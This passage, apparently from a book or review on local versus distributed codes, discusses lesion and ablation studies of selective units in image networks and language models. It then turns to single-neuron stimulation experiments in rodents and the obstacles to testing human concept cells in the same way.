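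Forcing a unit to be active tests whether its activity alone is enough to produce a response. Unit 1 fails this test because it adds only 1 to the sums for the dog and the cat. A local unit for the dog should pass, unless the next layer responds only when several copies of the unit are active.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They removed units one at a time and compared the effect on the network's overall error with each unit's mean selectivity. Gale and colleagues later found that this measure gives misleadingly high values.

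The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where 1 would mean that more selective units were always more important. Selectivity was therefore almost unrelated to importance in the digit network, while more selective units tended to be less important in the CIFAR-10 network. Almost all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading.

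Martin gives two reasons why early layers might behave this way. Their units detect simple features, such as edges, that many classes need, so the most useful units have low selectivity for any one class. Early layers also have fewer units. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 64 and the last had 512, so removing one unit takes away a much larger share of the first layer.

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether networks that generalise well depend less on single units. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, which forced the networks to memorise the answers, and then removed more and more units in random order. Accuracy usually fell faster in networks that had memorised more. They also trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. Removing units harmed the five networks that generalised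 best less than the five that generalised worst. They suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing units at random is more likely to damage something the network has learned.

This finding is useful for understanding generalisation, but it provides little evidence for or against local codes. A network can depend heavily on every unit if its code is dense and it has no spare units, and it can lose any one local unit without harm if it has five copies of each.

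### Losses confined to one class

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of what a specialised unit does. Suppose a network recognises 60 per cent of the images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a lesion makes it fail on every image of one class. Its overall accuracy falls from 60 to 59.94 per cent, a change most researchers would dismiss as noise.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They removed single units from networks trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of place. In one network trained on places, a unit in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A fall of 0.2 points over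 365 classes is a total of 73 points, so these two classes account for about half of the net loss. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy by more than 10 points in at least one class.

Some class will always be hit hardest by chance, so picking the worst of 365 exaggerates the effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions, which mix all the units in a layer. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single unit, so the units were specialised.

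They note that their results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Selective units contribute little to overall accuracy because each one matters to only a few classes. Removing units with higher mean selectivity also tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy in the class most affected.

But these units are not local codes for the classes they affect. Without the bed unit, the network still recognised most of the bedrooms it had recognised before. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units most important to a class, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points on average, and removing the ten most important lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. The knowledge needed to recognise a bedroom therefore seems to be spread over a dozen or so units, as one would expect of a sparse distributed code. Another unit responded to trade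 signs on a white background, and removing it made the network worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The unit has a fairly clear meaning, but the classes that depend on it have little else in common.

Dropout evidently does not push every network towards local codes. When Zhou and colleagues used it to randomly switch off half the units in the last convolutional layer during training, the units became less specialised. Removing any one of them did much less damage, and far fewer were interpretable. But in the 2018 simulations by Gale, Martin and Bowers, the same dropout rate slightly increased the number of local units.

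### A small network examined unit by unit

Martin ran a similar experiment on a smaller network, which had 704 hidden units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 76 per cent accuracy. Martin gave each unit three selectivity scores before removing it. The effects of removing the top-scoring units differed greatly.

| Measure | Top score | Preferred class | Effect of removing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
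| Mean selectivity | 1.00 | cats | no important loss in any class |
| Informedness | 0.72 | cars | no important loss in any class |
| Precision | 0.97 | cars | lost 15% of the cars it had recognised |

The unit in the first row was active for only one photograph, which showed a cat. This single response is enough to give the unit a perfect mean selectivity, and it explains why the network could work without it.

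The units whose removal did the most damage were not specialised. Without one unit in the second layer, the network failed to recognise 77 per cent of the deer it had previously recognised, but it also did worse on other classes, and its overall accuracy fell by about 15 per cent. On all three measures, this unit was most selective for horses. Across the network, the drop in accuracy for the worst-hit class had a correlation of 0.89 with the overall drop. A large drop in one class is therefore not enough to identify a specialised unit, which weakens the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, at least for small networks.

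Martin then looked for specialists, units whose removal made the network lose more than 5 per cent of its correct answers for some class, with that class making up more than half of the failures. Only 36 units, or 5 per cent of the network, met both criteria, and on average they were less selective than the rest. The 100 units with the highest informedness included two specialists, fewer than the five expected from a random choice. The photographs that the network got wrong after a lesion were often not the ones that had most activated the removed unit.

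Selectivity was also a weak guide to which class would suffer. For 17 to 20 per cent of units, depending on the measure, the unit's preferred class lost the largest proportion of its correct answers. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10 per cent. The preferred class accounted for the most failures in about 30 per cent of units.

Some classes are more fragile than others. Martin tested how well one could predict which class would suffer the largest proportional loss when a unit was removed. Always guessing the class that most often suffered it was right for 48 per cent of the units tested, whereas predictions from selectivity scores were right for 32 per cent at best. Zhou and colleagues had correctly predicted the worst-hit of 365 classes for about 38 per cent of units, but they did not publish a comparison with always guessing the same class. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* found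 that in two of three small image networks, the classes that were hardest to recognise lost the most accuracy after lesions. It concludes that neither a unit's activity, nor its selectivity, nor the effect of removing it is enough by itself to show how important the unit is.

Martin's network was also more likely than the larger ones to have redundant units, because it had about 70 hidden units for each class, while AlexNet has about 26 for each of 365 kinds of place. Most of Martin's selective units were in the last hidden layer, whose 512 units served only ten classes, so it is not surprising that the network could lose any one of them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units matter to most classes, some matter to a few, and some don't seem to matter at all.

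The dispute over lesions in image networks is about units with a strong preference, not local codes in the strict sense. A strictly local unit would have an informedness of 1, and neither Martin nor Gale and colleagues found one. The letter detectors in the recall network provide a more direct test. Removing a detector there had effects ranging from none to complete failure on its letter.

### Training against selectivity

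Lesions have another limitation, which is that they damage a network that has already learned to rely on the missing unit. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

classification error − α × average selectivity,

where the average covers the mean selectivity of all hidden units. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. These are the results for a network with 18 layers that learned Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

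| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with ordinary training |

Accuracy suffered only when average selectivity fell to about 0.10 or below. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity was reduced to a twentieth of the normal level. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest reward lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and a large one reduced it to about 25 per cent.

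Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combination of units they could find, to check whether the networks had merely spread their selectivity over several units. In general, that combination also became less selective as the penalty increased, although its selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

This is good evidence that image networks don't need much selectivity for classes. It is weaker evidence against local codes, because the penalty applies to an average. In a layer of 512 units, ten perfectly selective units add only 0.02 to the average, so a network could keep one for each of ten classes and still score very low. Mean selectivity can also be low for a unit that meets the strict local criterion. And a network that can learn to do without selective units may still use them when nobody stops it from learning them. The harm from rewarding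 selectivity is similarly hard to interpret, since the reward pushes all units towards single classes, including those that would otherwise detect features that many classes share. (Leavitt and Morcos did get similar results when they applied the pressure only to the last three layers, so the early layers are not the whole explanation.)

### Lesions in language models

The two units that Lakretz and colleagues found for singular and plural subjects are still among the clearest cases of single units that a language network depends on. However, according to Leavitt and Morcos, a 2019 study by Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest found that switching off the sentiment unit had equivocal effects on performance. A unit can therefore be an excellent indicator of sentiment without being essential to the network.

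Much of the recent work on lesions in language models concerns units that are active mainly for text in one language, such as French. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which Takeshi Kojima and colleagues changed the language a model wrote in by intervening on such units. These experiments usually change large groups of units, so a good control has to test whether any equally large disturbance would do the same damage.

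*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a control. The researchers selected 1 per cent of the units in Llama 3.1 8B as language units and set each one to its average activation for other languages. For comparison, they chose the same number of random units in the same layers and moved each by the same number of standard deviations. Changing the random units did about 1 per cent as much damage to the target language as changing the language units. The damage score for the random units was 0.013 for both the target language and the others, while the language units scored 0.006 on the other languages. In a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, changing the language units did between 23 and 378 times as much damage as changing the random ones, depending on the language.

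This is strong evidence that the groups have specific functions, and a good reason to doubt that selective units are mere by-products. It does not show that any single unit represents French. In a model of this size, 1 per cent is thousands of units, and each might contribute a different word, ending or piece of grammar.

Some of these groups were also surprisingly hard to switch off. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), setting the units to zero did not have the required effect. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama 3.1 8B and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where even −2 was not enough. The rest of the network may be able to compensate when the units are set to zero. Alternatively, the negative values may disturb the next layer in a way the units never do in normal use, a danger Morcos and colleagues had warned about. Setting random units to the same values would help to distinguish between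 these explanations.

Other researchers now intervene on features instead of units. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) changes the language a model prefers by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder, and it contrasts this with a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues that switched groups of MLP units on and off. If features give better control, that may be because a language is spread over many units that also do other things. But a successful intervention on features doesn't rule out that a single unit would have worked too.

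A claim that one unit represents one person requires the same comparisons as a claim that thousands of units represent one language. Researchers need to make an equally large change to random units in the same layer, and to test the model on other people, especially those similar to the person in question.

### Stimulating neurons in rats and mice

Neuroscientists have done the opposite experiment in animals, by making a single neuron fire. In 2008 Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated their barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. They then used an electrode next to one neuron to make that neuron fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation. The effect was small, averaging an extra response in about 5 per cent of trials, and it varied greatly between neurons. Neurons that probably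 inhibit others had stronger and more variable effects than those that probably excite them.

So one neuron among millions can influence what an animal does. Houweling and Brecht took this as a sign that the cortex represents sensations with far fewer neurons than people had thought. But the result does not show that the code is local, because a neuron in a distributed code could also occasionally change what the animal does. The rats had also learned to report any unusual activity in that part of the brain, so their responses do not reveal what the neuron normally represents.

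The effect also depends on where the neuron is. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single neurons in the part of the thalamus that passes whisker signals on to the cortex, and the rats responded no more often than without stimulation. The result surprised them because the region has relatively few neurons. They concluded that its code is more distributed.

*Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation* (Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues, 2014) later showed that rats are sensitive even to the timing of one neuron's spikes. Borst and Houweling (2018) tested whether stimulating a neuron would help rats detect a touch, in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*. For excitatory neurons, the effect was related to how the neuron responded to whisker movement, and strong activity in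 one very sensitive neuron could improve detection. This is closer to a test of selectivity, because the neurons' own preferences predicted their influence, whereas Martin found only a weak link between the two in an image network. However, a neuron that responds strongly to touch is much less selective than one that responds to a single familiar thing.

Researchers can now use light to stimulate chosen neurons. They give the neurons genes for two proteins, one that is sensitive to light and one that glows when a neuron is active, then aim a laser at the cells they want. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick when neurons in barrel cortex were stimulated this way, in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* They targeted between 5 and 200 neurons at a time and counted how many became active, on average a little under half. Mice began to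 notice the stimulation at about 14 active neurons, and adding more made little difference beyond about 37. The threshold fell as the mice learned.

Dalgleish and colleagues' figure of fourteen neurons does not conflict with Houweling and Brecht's result from stimulating single neurons. Houweling and Brecht found a slight average bias, which could easily go unnoticed on a curve for whole groups of neurons. Dalgleish and colleagues also stimulated only excitatory neurons near the surface of the cortex, while Borst and Houweling's data suggest that inhibitory and deeper neurons have a disproportionate influence. *The emergence of molecular systems neuroscience* describes another experiment, in which manipulating as few as two neurons in the visual cortex changed both the network's activity and the animal's behaviour. We cannot tell from these numbers whether the code is local. Dalgleish and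 colleagues picked neurons that had the light-sensitive protein, regardless of which stimuli they responded to best, so they measured how many neurons are needed but did not test whether it matters which ones.

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) chose neurons by their preferences. Place cells in the hippocampus are active when an animal is in a particular location. The researchers let mice explore a virtual environment, identified the place cells for locations that mattered in a memory task, and stimulated a small number of them, which was enough to bias the mice's behaviour. This is the closest experiment to a test of concept cells, since place cells are in the same part of the brain and each has a recognisable preference. The result shows that the brain uses these cells' signals, but because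 the researchers stimulated several cells together, it does not establish that any one of them would have been enough.

Such experiments can be hard to interpret. In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, researchers stimulated about 20 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, all of which responded most strongly to the same orientation. When the mice were alert, stimulation helped them detect faint patterns of that orientation but made them worse at detecting clear ones. When they were less engaged, it had no reliable effect. A single test could therefore have suggested that the neurons help detection, hinder it or have no effect. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* adds that effects can fade over repeated trials, and recommends timing the stimulation to the brain's ongoing activity.

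### Why nobody has tested human concept cells this way

The obvious experiment is to make the Jennifer Aniston neuron fire and see whether the patient thinks of her, or recognises a blurred photograph of her more easily. Nobody has done this, largely because the methods that work in rodents don't suit patients. Light can control only neurons that contain a light-sensitive protein. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* explains that this protein comes from microbes and has to be introduced into the cells. Doing that to a healthy part of someone's brain for research would be hard to justify. The laser also has to reach the cells, and the human hippocampus lies several centimetres deep, whereas Dalgleish and colleagues worked less than a quarter of a millimetre below the surface of the brain.

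A current through one of the wires that patients with epilepsy already have in the relevant brain area would excite many neurons around its tip, most of which are unrelated to Aniston. To stimulate only one cell, Houweling and Brecht had to bring an electrode right up to it, which can't be done with the patients' wires because they are fixed in place during surgery.

Switching the neuron off would be no easier and would probably reveal nothing. Waydo and colleagues estimate that each familiar thing activates about five million neurons in the medial temporal lobe, so the others would still do the same work if one were lost.

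Even with a safe method, an effect as small as the one in rats would take a long time to find. Suppose a patient reported thinking of Aniston in 10 per cent of trials without stimulation and 15 per cent of trials with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 700 trials of each kind.
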